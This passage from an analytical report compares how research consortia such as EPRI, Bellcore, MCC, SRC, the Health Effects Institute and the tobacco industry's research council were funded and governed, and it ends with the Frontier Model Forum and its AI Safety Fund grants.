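A price list that EPRI prepared for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which owns mostly coal and gas plants, shows how a member buys research today. In 2025 the cooperative was in the last year of a three-year agreement to spend at least $250,000 a year on research outside the nuclear programme. It could choose from dozens of separate programmes, many priced at $36,810 each after a 15 per cent discount.

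The power generation programmes marked on the list as funded by the cooperative included boiler life, power plant piping, steam chemistry, water treatment and groundwater. Programmes on solar power, energy storage, and advanced generation with carbon capture were available at $36,810 each but were not marked as funded. Members can also buy narrower pieces of research, such as work on switches for overhead power lines for $8,304 or a study of how bird droppings corrode overhead wires for $40,000.

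These are sensible purchases for a cooperative with about 2,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. They also show how a shared research agenda changes when each member pays mainly for research on problems at its own plants. Kentucky had taken no steps towards deregulation by 1997, according to Cohen and Sanyal's index, so the menu is not only for utilities that face competition but has become EPRI's normal way of selling research.

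The three-year commitment and the minimum payment restore some of the stability of the old dues, so EPRI can plan ahead without forcing members to pay for every programme. But a member's promise to spend $250,000 a year on programmes it chooses is a much weaker commitment than a formula that funds the whole budget.

### How much survival proves

In EPRI's defence, it survived the loss of its guaranteed income. Utilities still pay it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although they are free to leave. It also still takes up new problems. The EPRI Journal (2025) describes DCFlex, a project with technology companies and others on how data centres could adjust their electricity use to help the grid. In 2019 EPRI and the Gas Technology Institute started a five-year programme on low-carbon energy, including hydrogen, which is not a short-term interest.

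The smaller budget may also have been better spent. If nine in ten results in some fields went largely unused in the 1980s, cutting research by a third did not necessarily reduce the public benefits by a third. GAO said in 1998 that the economic consequences of the cuts were unclear. Cohen and Sanyal wrote that regulators may have pushed utilities to do more research than was worthwhile.

EPRI has survived partly because competition never reached much of the industry. Traditional utilities that own both power plants and lines, together with publicly owned utilities, still account for most electricity sales, according to the National Academies. *Fifteen Years Later* (Hirsh 2013) describes how restructuring also disappointed many of its supporters. Many of EPRI's members therefore still have captive customers and regulators who may approve the dues. EPRI would be a better example of a research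 consortium surviving thin margins if most of its income came from companies with neither captive customers nor such regulators.

Public money has also become more important. Federal and state contracts and grants brought EPRI $67 million in 2025, up from $34 million the year before. Without them, its revenue would have fallen by about $15 million.

The National Academies conclude that EPRI shrank and now has to rely on smaller, shorter funding commitments, which limit its ability to take on long-term, high-risk research. On this evidence, an established consortium can survive the loss of guaranteed dues, but it is likely to become smaller and more like a contract research firm. EPRI did not take over the long-term work that utilities dropped in the 1990s, because the utilities cut their funding for it at the same time and for the same reason.

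The nuclear programme is the main exception to this pattern of separate customers buying separate services. It cost $184 million in 2025, more than a third of EPRI's spending. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, EPRI set up a centre to analyse what had gone wrong and recommend improvements for other plants. Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to keep paying for such work even when they compete on price, since a serious accident at one company's reactor can lead to new rules and public opposition for all of them.

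## How much basic research consortia do

SEMATECH concentrated on manufacturing, and EPRI came to sell its research one programme at a time, so neither shows what happens when a consortium sets out to do long-term research. Three other American consortia, Bellcore, MCC and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), began with that aim, and only SRC still operates as a consortium. There is also statistical evidence from Japan, where the government sponsored more than a hundred research consortia between 1980 and 1992.

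### Bellcore and its seven owners

Before 1984, AT&T's local telephone companies paid for Bell Laboratories through a state-approved charge on their revenue. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) credits this steady income with almost six decades of research, which produced the transistor and the laser. According to the company history *Telcordia Technologies Inc*, the judge who oversaw AT&T's breakup let it keep most of Bell Labs but required the seven new regional companies to set up a joint research organization, Bellcore, partly for national security. The companies agreed to support Bellcore for about five to seven years initially.

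AIP's *Physics Today* (1984) reported that Bellcore's research department started with about 350 people from Bell Labs and a budget of $72 million. The department planned to have 480 people by the end of 1985, about the size of the research area of Bell Labs in the early 1950s. Its work ranged from mathematics to the physics of new semiconductor materials. John Rowell, who ran the solid-state laboratory, said its main task was to "maintain a window on the world of research", and thought it could do so only by contributing research of its own.

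The way the owners paid for research gave it some protection. They funded 70 per cent of Bellcore project by project but split the cost of research equally, so each paid about $10 million for a $72 million programme. A council with one vice president from each company voted on the size of broad projects, each with 20 or 30 researchers. A company could vote against a project but could not simply decline to pay its share. The owners also had separate territories, so they could share a discovery without helping a competitor.

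The arrangement seems to have increased research at first. The companies from the old Bell System employed about 1,200 researchers in 1981 and 1,920 in 1997, according to figures that the National Research Council quotes. But the industry was growing quickly in the 1990s, and the figures do not show how many of these researchers did fundamental work.

Bellcore's research changed as its owners began to expect competition. George Heilmeier, who became chief executive in 1991, made the consortium more market-driven and found customers beyond its seven owners. He asked researchers who proposed a project what difference success would make, how much the work would cost and how long it would take. Simon Fraser University's *Just When You Thought You Have Learned It All* reports that he also asked, "How do our customers get paid?" These questions are hard to answer for basic research, though they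 do not rule out long-term research.

Hoke reported in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that by 1995 Bellcore's owners had become less willing to use the shared laboratory, and that many of its more talented senior researchers had been leaving for several years. That April the owners put Bellcore up for sale. It had 6,000 employees and an annual budget of about $1 billion, 80 per cent of it from the owners. Most of its work by then concerned technical standards, software and services such as allocating telephone numbers.

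Bellcore's owners had several reasons to sell. They were pursuing different strategies in video and wireless services, and some now saw each other as potential rivals. According to Andrews, in *Psst! Want to Buy a Research Lab?*, they had also decided that a consortium was the wrong place to develop technology for themselves. The regional companies were also legally barred from manufacturing equipment, and the ban extended to Bellcore as long as they owned it.

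An executive told RCR Wireless that the owners were selling because they no longer had a common purpose. Money does not seem to have been the main problem, since they were still contributing equally to a budget of more than $1 billion in 1996. Like the electric utilities, they acted on the prospect of competition, deciding to sell ten months before Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone service to competition.

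SAIC, a technology contractor, bought Bellcore from the Baby Bells. The expected price was $700 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baby Bells May Sell Bellcore to San Diego Firm for $700 Million*. The laboratory then had to find support elsewhere, and it made what the National Research Council calls radical changes in the scope and direction of its research. In 2005, by then renamed Telcordia, it contributed 4 of the 1,352 papers at two leading communications conferences.

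But research at single firms was declining too. All American companies together contributed only 50 of those papers. AT&T cut research spending from nearly $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, after its telephone revenue collapsed. Lucent, which had inherited most of Bell Labs, kept spending about 1 per cent of its revenue on research, including basic science, but its revenue was shrinking. Bellcore did not outlast the single-firm laboratories, but keeping it might not have saved much fundamental research.

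Cable television executives founded their industry's consortium, CableLabs, in the late 1980s. It writes specifications and tests equipment but does no fundamental research. Cable companies could still build fibre-optic networks because Bell Labs and government programmes had already paid for much of the underlying science. CableLabs shows that a consortium can be useful to its members for many years while they free-ride on basic research done elsewhere.

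### MCC's retreat from long horizons

MCC, which the American computer industry formed in response to Japanese competition, also began with long-term goals. Each of its ten founding companies paid $500,000 for shares and a further fee for each research programme it joined, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) reports that the projects were designed to last 6 to 10 years. But most of the work aimed at recognizable applications such as chip packaging and software design, so it was not basic research in the strict sense.

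The Cyc project is MCC's best claim to have done work that single firms would not do. In 1984 Doug Lenat, a computer scientist recruited from Stanford University, began writing down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use, hoping to give it common sense. Ten years later the system contained two million rules, according to Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*. Nobody yet knew whether it would be useful, and companies rarely fund such uncertain research for a decade.

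But members made little use of much of MCC's research. The founders had expected companies to lend the consortium researchers who would later bring its ideas back. The companies would not part with their best people, so MCC's first chief executive, Bob Inman, hired about 90 per cent of the researchers from outside. The researchers sent members reports that often went unread. From 1985 to 1988, MCC wrote most of its chip-design software in a programming language that none of its members ever adopted. An executive at Honeywell, a founding member, said the company had spent more than $16 million and received nothing for it.

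Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal announced in early 1987 that they would leave MCC at the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium*, 1987). The National Academies still listed Lockheed as a member in 1992, so it may have returned. Many of the founding members had invested heavily in mainframe computers and had to shrink when that business collapsed. David Gibson, who co-wrote a book about MCC, suggested that they found it easier to cut their payments to the consortium than to lay off colleagues.

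From the start, MCC's members paid for each programme separately, so MCC never had a general subscription like EPRI's to lose. In 1986 ten companies were paying for its software programme and eleven for chip packaging, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs*. The main change over the following years was in what members could buy. Inman's successor, Grant Dove, shortened the timetables of many projects and reorganized them around members' needs. From 1988 MCC also let companies that were not full members join research projects.

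The next chief executive, Craig Fields, went further. He ended some long-standing projects, made researchers define a target market and encouraged them to start companies. Some of these companies made good use of research that members had turned down. One sold $3.5 million of software for moving data between databases in its first full year. But researchers began to expect their work to end up in a new company, and members felt neglected. Fields resigned in March 1994, and his successor closed the consortium's venture business.

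By then, companies were paying MCC less than half of the $60 million or more a year they had paid in the late 1980s. Government money had risen from nothing to more than $10 million, according to Werner's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994). That money made up for only part of the loss, and MCC had to compete for nearly all of it. MCC shut down in 2000.

Of the three American consortia, MCC is the closest to a case of companies under financial pressure deciding whether to keep paying for shared long-term research. Its members mostly cut back. But Werner, a former MCC manager, thought the consortium had caused much of the trouble itself, because researchers often chose projects that interested them over the members' most pressing problems. Members had been told to expect research worth five or ten times their contributions, and many did not think they were getting their money back.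 A better-run consortium might have kept more of its income, but probably by shortening its projects sooner.

### Why the Semiconductor Research Corporation has lasted

SRC has no large laboratory of its own and pays for research at universities. It runs its current network of research centres, the Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0), with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme supports seven centres, each shared by several universities and devoted to one research theme. Chip and defence companies take part, according to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which leads one of the centres (UIUC, 2023).

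DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018) describes the first JUMP programme, a five-year programme of up to $200 million whose cost DARPA and industry shared. It funded six centres to work on technology for 2025 and beyond, so the research was at least seven years ahead of its expected use, about twice as far ahead as most industry-led consortia look. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Jump Announces New Research Centers*, the centres worked on subjects such as new materials and devices, computer architecture and intelligent memory to address "fundamental physical problems" in future computers.

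JUMP cost at most $40 million a year, or less than $7 million per centre, which is small for an industry-wide effort. Bellcore's research budget for 1984 would have been about $175 million in 2018 prices, more than four times as much. SRC has other programmes, but JUMP alone could not replace even one large industrial laboratory.

Universities seem to solve some of the problems that damaged MCC. Chip companies care less about owning particular university patents than about following new science and hiring good graduates, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Graduates who join a chip company bring their knowledge of the research with them, as MCC's founders had hoped their borrowed employees would. Universities also have other income, so SRC can shrink in a bad year without closing a laboratory and dismissing its staff.

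However, paying universities does not guarantee long-term research. Wesley Cohen and colleagues found that most joint centres of universities and industry concentrated on companies' fairly immediate problems, according to Issues in Science and Technology. DARPA's money and interest in distant technology may have helped to keep SRC's centres on long-term work. But public money does not fully explain SRC's survival, since MCC also received a good deal of it in its last years. The low cost to each member probably mattered as well.

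SRC is the best American example of a lasting consortium that pays for basic research. Its founders created it mainly because they worried that universities did too little research on silicon, not to replace work that chip makers had dropped.

### What Japanese patents show

Japan has had many more consortia than the United States, which makes statistical comparison possible. Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on nearly all the company consortia that the Japanese government helped organize from 1980 to 1992. The government tried to choose firms with complementary skills. About 145 of the consortia had enough data for the main analysis.

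Branstetter and Sakakibara measured results by patents. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents, and the economists counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project. They also counted patents that the same firms obtained in the United States. Japanese companies tended to seek American patents only for their more promising ideas, so this count gives some indication of quality.

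Members patented more after a consortium began, but so did similar firms outside it. The simplest comparison, adjusted for research spending and earlier patents, suggests that members had about 56 per cent more patents than the other firms a year after the start. The lead fell to about 14 per cent in the eighth year, which was within the margin of error, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back some applications because they often had to assign patents from joint research to the consortium while it was running.

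When they compared each firm with its own past, the gain was only about 5 per cent, measured by American patents. This figure is more believable because the comparison removes lasting differences between members and other firms. An earlier study by the same economists also found a modest gain of 4 to 8 per cent in patents per dollar of research for each additional consortium a firm took part in during a year (Sakakibara, *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*).

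In the second part of their analysis, Branstetter and Sakakibara examined which consortia did best. They measured the potential for spillovers by comparing the technical fields in which members held patents, assuming that firms in similar fields can learn more from each other. They measured rivalry by how often members sold products in the same markets, using data on 591 narrowly defined markets. Their measure of basic research came from a survey of research managers. The table shows how a firm's patents changed with each feature across the consortia it joined.

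| Feature of the consortium | Estimate (standard error) | Approximate change in patents if the feature is one standard deviation higher | Estimate after also adjusting for all other differences between consortia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar technology (potential spillovers) | 0.64 (0.11) | 14% more | 1.09 (0.32) |
| Same product markets (rivalry) | −0.47 (0.16) | 8% fewer | −0.46 (0.32) |
| More basic research | 0.60 (0.10) | 38% more | Not possible |

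The result for spillovers is the most reliable because it holds in every version of the analysis. The data give only limited support to the theory's prediction that competition between members will undermine a consortium. In the strictest version, the margin of error is too large to distinguish the effect of rivalry from zero, and among the consortia with survey data the estimate is positive.

The estimate for basic research is large, and it held up when Branstetter and Sakakibara added other features of the consortia. But it is based on only 531 observations, compared with 1,910 for the estimates in the first two rows. The survey score also combines several questions, including how ambitious the project was and how developed the industry was, so it may partly measure ambition or the youth of a field. The managers answered when their projects had ended or nearly ended, so they already knew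 how the projects had gone.

Some of the consortium's apparent benefit, including some of the patents, may have come from members' own research. When members thought a technology had commercial promise, they often ran a parallel programme in-house, and spending on it cannot be separated from the rest of their spending in the data. The consortium was therefore not replacing members' own research in the fields they cared about most.

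### How the choice of projects could mislead

Firms and governments do not choose consortia at random, and Sakakibara calls this the greatest limitation of research on consortia. Officials prefer companies with strong laboratories and may prefer technologies that already look promising. If so, members would have produced more patents than other firms even if the consortium had done nothing.

For example, suppose patents are about to rise by 40 per cent in one field and 10 per cent in another, whatever the government does. Officials set up a basic research consortium in the first field and an applied research consortium in the second. A company that joins both will see its patents rise much more in the first field. Basic research will appear to have caused the difference, although neither consortium had any effect.

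Comparing the company with itself does not solve this problem, because the difference lies in the fields. Adjusting for everything particular to each consortium would help, but it would make the effect of basic research impossible to measure, because every member of a consortium has the same basic research score. Comparing members with non-members in the same fields is more useful, because non-members' patents would also rise if the fields were promising. Branstetter and Sakakibara report similar results after adding such firms, which makes it less likely that promising fields explain the whole finding. However, non-members may still have had worse ideas within those fields.

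The bias could also run the other way if a government reserves its support for research too difficult for single firms, which would make consortia look less productive than they are. Still, the sharp drop from the simplest comparison to the strictest suggests that much of the apparent benefit came from the choice of strong firms.

Evidence from participants also suggests a modest effect. In 398 survey responses, research managers mostly named intangible benefits, such as training researchers, and did not regard consortia as critical to their competitive position. Branstetter and Sakakibara found similar results when they applied their method to consortia sponsored by the US Advanced Technology Program, so the findings are not limited to Japan, although the American consortia also received public money.

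### When long-term work lasts

Long-term research seems to last when consortium members lose little by sharing it. Bellcore's owners paid equally for research while they had separate territories, and SRC's research is too far from any product for sharing it to hurt members much. Japanese consortia often brought together firms that were not direct rivals. The estimates suggest that consortia work best when members use similar technology but sell in different markets, such as two companies that use the same laser technology in printers and in medical equipment. Firms in a commoditized industry can learn a lot from each other but have more reason to keep what they know to themselves.

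The consortia that did long-term research got at least some of their money from sources other than members' profits in competitive markets. The Japanese government and DARPA provided public money, and Bellcore's owners were regulated monopolies. MCC started with only private money, and within a few years its members pressed for quicker results.

In-house research also matters because it gives firms absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research. Japanese companies usually set up their own research groups to absorb a consortium's results, and firms that did more research tended to gain more. MCC's members had researchers too, but few of them worked closely with the consortium.

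Consortia may also be least common where competition is fiercest. According to Sakakibara, Japanese firms joined them more often in industries where competition was weak and where firms had trouble capturing the returns from their research. That trouble also discourages firms from doing research on their own, so in this respect consortia formed where they were most needed. But the finding on competition suggests that price pressure would make consortia harder to form.

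Three American cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. SRC has university researchers, public money and low costs, and no similar consortium lacks just one of them. The Japanese data cover many more cases, but all had some government involvement. Companies often don't publicize purely private consortia, since rivals can infer where research is heading just from knowing that one exists.

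The cases also do not cleanly test the effect of falling margins. Bellcore's owners sold it while their market was booming, so its history shows the effect of rivalry more than of falling margins. MCC's members did face a collapsing business, but they also had good reasons to be dissatisfied with what they were getting from MCC.

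## Who controls a pooled research budget, and whether its results are believed

SEMATECH's members could judge its research by trying it in their own factories. Research on whether an industry's products are dangerous is harder to judge, because most people who need the answer cannot check it themselves. If they distrust the research's funder, even good work does little to settle the question.

Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute (HEI) since 1980. American cigarette companies jointly funded what became the Council for Tobacco Research from 1954 until 1998. Both bodies recruited respected scientists and funded real science, but the council was later used as evidence in a fraud case.

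### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 Congress made vehicle makers responsible for testing whether their emissions harmed health. The EPA did not trust the companies' research, and the companies disputed the science behind the EPA's rules. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". An executive at the engine maker Cummins and an EPA official persuaded both sides to fund a separate institute, according to Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. Each side paid about $3 million a year. Split equally among the 24 manufacturers taking part in the mid-1980s, the industry's half would have cost each about $125,000.

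The funders have the most influence over HEI when its board is chosen. Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must both agree to each board member, and that no current employee of a sponsor can serve. Either side can therefore reject a candidate, but neither can fill the board with allies. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The board appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

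The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the committees choose and supervise studies. Sponsors and outside scientists suggest topics, but a research committee sets the final priorities and invites applications. Outside experts score the applications, the committee recommends studies from among the best, and the board approves them. The committee then monitors each study. If a study involves human subjects or is likely to influence regulation, independent auditors also check it partway through.

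When a study funded by the Health Effects Institute (HEI) ends, the researchers must report all their analyses, including those that found no effect. A review committee that had no part in the study examines the report with the help of outside experts. At least two biostatisticians take part in each review, and HEI's contracts give it the right to see the underlying data. HEI publishes the committee's commentary on the findings with the full report, free of charge.

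The funders cannot block publication because no step in this process needs their consent. An engine maker that dislikes a finding about diesel exhaust can criticize it, oppose future board members, or stop paying at HEI's next five-year funding renewal. Withdrawing funding is a serious threat, but it would probably come too late to stop the study.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* reported as early as 1986 that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective. But a National Academy of Sciences review in 1993 found that the research, though of high quality, lacked relevance and timeliness, as Guston and colleagues report. Members of commercial consortia such as MCC pushed for quick, useful results, whereas HEI's independence left its sponsors with too little influence to get them. HEI later adopted a strategic plan and began to reanalyse important studies by other researchers.

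### The Six Cities reanalysis

The Harvard Six Cities study followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences between people, the researchers found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked fine particles to early death. The EPA relied on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997.

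Industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the studies were reliable. They could not check the data because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. According to Greenbaum, the EPA, industry and Congress all called for HEI to reanalyze the studies. HEI's board appointed an expert panel to oversee the work, and a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa got access to all the data.

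The team first checked samples of the data against the original records and repeated the calculations. It found few errors and got nearly the same results. The difference in death rates was 28 per cent instead of 26 per cent for the Six Cities study, and 18 per cent instead of 17 per cent for the larger study. The team then tested whether something other than fine particles could explain the deaths, including exposure to dust and fumes at work, income, climate and access to health care.

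The link to air pollution held up in most of these tests, though it was stronger among people with less education. In the larger study, sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher death rates, and adjusting for it weakened the apparent effect of fine particles. The reanalysis therefore confirmed that the original researchers had done their work properly, but did not prove that fine particles alone caused the deaths.

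The EPA continued to rely on the studies and tightened its daily limit on fine particles in 2006. Industry groups had already challenged the 1997 limits in court, but they argued mainly about the EPA's legal powers and whether it had to consider costs. The Supreme Court rejected those arguments in 2001.

The dispute over access to the data continued after the reanalysis. A House committee subpoenaed the data in 2013, and in January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not available for others to check. A court struck the rule down within weeks.

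### When one of the two funders pulls back

The design of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) depends on both the EPA and industry wanting its research. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015–2020, about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HEI's annual report shows that EPA grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the combined total fell from 45 to 30 per cent.

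The timing of grants may partly explain one year's drop. The EPA also paid HEI $5.1 million for separate energy research, more than twice as much as the year before. Even so, HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and $3.8 million of what remained carried donor restrictions.

Future EPA funding is uncertain. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee told the EPA, in *Senate Report 119-46*, to halt the planned closure of its own research office. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting the agency's budget by 20 per cent for fiscal 2027. Both chambers later passed bills that would mostly keep funding at the 2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. HEI says it is looking for more sponsors and funders.

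The EPA may also have less use for the research. In January 2026 it said it would stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). A regulator that gives less weight to those benefits has less reason to pay for studies of them, and does less to offset the vehicle makers' influence.

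### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953, soon after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response. The following month they placed advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

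The first scientific director of the Council for Tobacco Research was Clarence Cook Little, a prominent geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. A board of outside scientists reviewed grant applications from universities and hospitals. Over four decades the council gave out more than $200 million, and grant holders published their work in ordinary scientific journals.

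Much of this money went to research on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, not on whether smoking caused them. Members usually push a consortium towards short-term work, but the cigarette companies had a reason to support slow, open-ended research. While it continued, they could tell the public that the case against smoking was unproven.

From the mid-1960s, company lawyers also chose "special projects" that did not go through the scientific board. They favoured researchers who might find other explanations for smokers' illnesses, or who might testify for the companies in court or before Congress. The money passed through the council, which made the projects look more independent than they were.

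The council also pressured some researchers directly. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a council contract in the 1970s, later testified that its representatives pressed him not to call the resulting growths cancer. He said they warned him he would lose his funding.

Lawsuits brought out documents about the Council for Tobacco Research's special projects. In 1992 federal judge H. Lee Sarokin found evidence that tobacco companies had used the council to deceive the public. An appeals court set aside his ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case because his strong language made him appear biased.

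The government's later racketeering case gives firmer evidence, because it went through a full trial. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and had used the council to do it. She found that the special projects had served the companies' legal defence and public relations. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009, but told Kessler to dismiss the case against the council, which had stopped operating and was unlikely to break the law again. The companies had agreed to dissolve it in their 1998 settlements with American states.

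### Four safeguards

The contrast suggests four safeguards for a pool that studies its members' products.

| Safeguard | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| A second funder with opposed interests | The EPA, which regulates the vehicle makers | None |
| A board the payers do not appoint | Both sides must agree to each member, and no sponsor's employee can serve | Company executives were in charge, and outside scientists reviewed ordinary grants |
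| Open publication | HEI publishes every result with an independent commentary | Grant holders could publish, but the council did not have to release everything it paid for |
| Money committed for years | Five-year funding periods | The companies paid for more than 40 years |

The council had steady funding in practice, and it had far more money than HEI. But steady funding protects a pool's independence only if the pool is independent to begin with. Open publication is also not enough by itself. Most of the council's grant holders could publish whatever they found, but that could not correct for the questions the council chose not to ask.

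The second safeguard should be that no funder can choose the board's members alone, as at HEI, where both funders have a say. The board's authority must also cover every project. The tobacco council had a competent scientific board, but the lawyers bypassed it. For the same reason, it matters who runs the AI Safety Fund as well as how much money it has.

A second funder seems to matter most, because it has a reason to look for bias and the power to object. But two cases are too few to prove this, and the industries differed in other ways. Cigarette companies had more to lose from honest research than vehicle makers, who could fit cleaner engines and go on selling cars.

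A third case makes the difference between industries a less likely explanation. In 2007 Volkswagen, BMW, Daimler and the parts supplier Bosch founded a European research group on transport and health, without a regulator as co-funder. In 2014 the group paid for an experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a car that Volkswagen had rigged to run cleaner in laboratory tests. It never published the results, and it closed in 2017. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler companies also sponsor HEI.

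### Why people trust some company laboratories

One objection to this list is that company laboratories have none of these safeguards, except perhaps steady money, yet some produce research that is widely trusted. Physicists believed Bell Labs about the transistor even though AT&T paid for the work and employed the researchers. Dismissing all such research would mean rejecting a lot of good science.

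Other laboratories could check AT&T's claims about the transistor by building their own, so physicists did not have to trust the company. A company's research is also easier to believe when it reports something that harms the company's interests. Neither reason for belief applies when a company says its product is safe based on tests that only it can run.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is honest. Suppose a product is harmful, and a company runs five studies that each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. On average, four will find it and one will miss it. If the company publishes only the one that missed it, outsiders see a properly conducted study that found no harm.

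Something similar happened at the cigarette maker Philip Morris. In the early 1980s a company scientist, Victor DeNoble, found that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to get nicotine, a sign that it was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and closed his laboratory in 1984. He described the work to Congress in 1994.

The objection therefore narrows the list's scope. A company needs a funder with opposing interests or an outside board, or some substitute, when it holds the only evidence and would profit from a reassuring answer, but not when it publishes a method that others can test. One substitute is to let independent researchers examine confidential data without releasing it, as Krewski's team did with the Six Cities records. A company could allow this for its own safety tests without joining a pool, as long as it could not stop the researchers from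 publishing their findings.

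## The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the nearest thing the leading AI companies have to SEMATECH or EPRI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and helped set up the AI Safety Fund (AISF) that autumn. The Forum has no laboratory, and its staff mostly organize working groups, write guidance and manage grants.

### Members, directors and fees

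Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale to join. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer almost a year behind the leaders could therefore join, so the six members may not be the only companies that could pay.

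Members must also have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and must support safety research, including tests by outsiders. These rules are written for companies that already do their own safety work, but they set no minimum amount, so a member could probably cut that work substantially and still meet them.

The Forum is a business association under US tax law, a 501(c)(6) organization, not a charity. It says it does not lobby, though it responds to government requests for comment and testified to a House subcommittee on AI security in June 2026.

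Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to a tax filing reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes non-profits' records. The Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists six directors, one from each company. Four work in policy or global affairs, and the other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. A board like this is better suited to agreeing on common practices than to choosing experiments.

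The Forum's annual membership fee is probably $500,000, though this is an inference from its financial totals. Members' fees brought it operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The tax filing for the year to June 2024 shows exactly $2 million in dues, or $500,000 each if the four founders paid equally. Six members paying the same fee would bring in $3 million. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024.

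New members must promise financial support for at least three years, which at $500,000 a year would come to $1.5 million each. If the founders made the same promise in 2023, it expired in mid-2026. All four founders publicly backed a Forum project in November 2026, so there is no sign that any of them left when the commitment ended.

The Forum spent only about $1 million in its first year, because it hired its director in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024. It spent $402,000 on pay, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. The AI Safety Fund began awarding grants in April 2024, but the Forum's filing shows none because an outside body was running the fund. By fiscal 2025, programmes made up 61 per cent of the Forum's spending and administration 35 per cent.

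### Where the AI Safety Fund's money went

The fund's eight donors were the Forum's four founding companies, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. Amazon and Meta are not among them. The Forum has described the fund both as "$10 million+" and as a $12 million initiative. Even if the four founding companies had paid all $12 million, they would have averaged $3 million each.

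| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $330,000 | About $470,000 |
| How recipients were found | By invitation | From more than 100 proposals |
| Who ran the fund | The Meridian Institute | Meridian until mid-2025, then the Forum |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

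The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund independently at first, and an advisory committee was to guide how it shared the results. The fund paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction made the work easier for outsiders, who could use the same models as everyone else, but it also excluded unreleased models, where a warning would be most useful.

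In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. This removed the outside body between the companies and the grants, so the fund now has a weaker form of one of the safeguards that protect the Health Effects Institute. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the review of proposals as rigorous but does not name the reviewers.

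The handover may also have slowed the second round. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, but the Forum did not award the grants until November, a long wait in a field where companies release new models several times a year.

The two rounds together used about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million of a $12 million fund before running costs. The remainder is probably smaller, since the Forum's director wrote in the annual report that more than $10 million had been allocated. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety research. In August 2026 the fund's Frontier Model Forum page still listed the same eight donors and no news since the December 2025 grants. Without new donations, the fund can afford only a few more grants.

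### The Virology Capabilities Test

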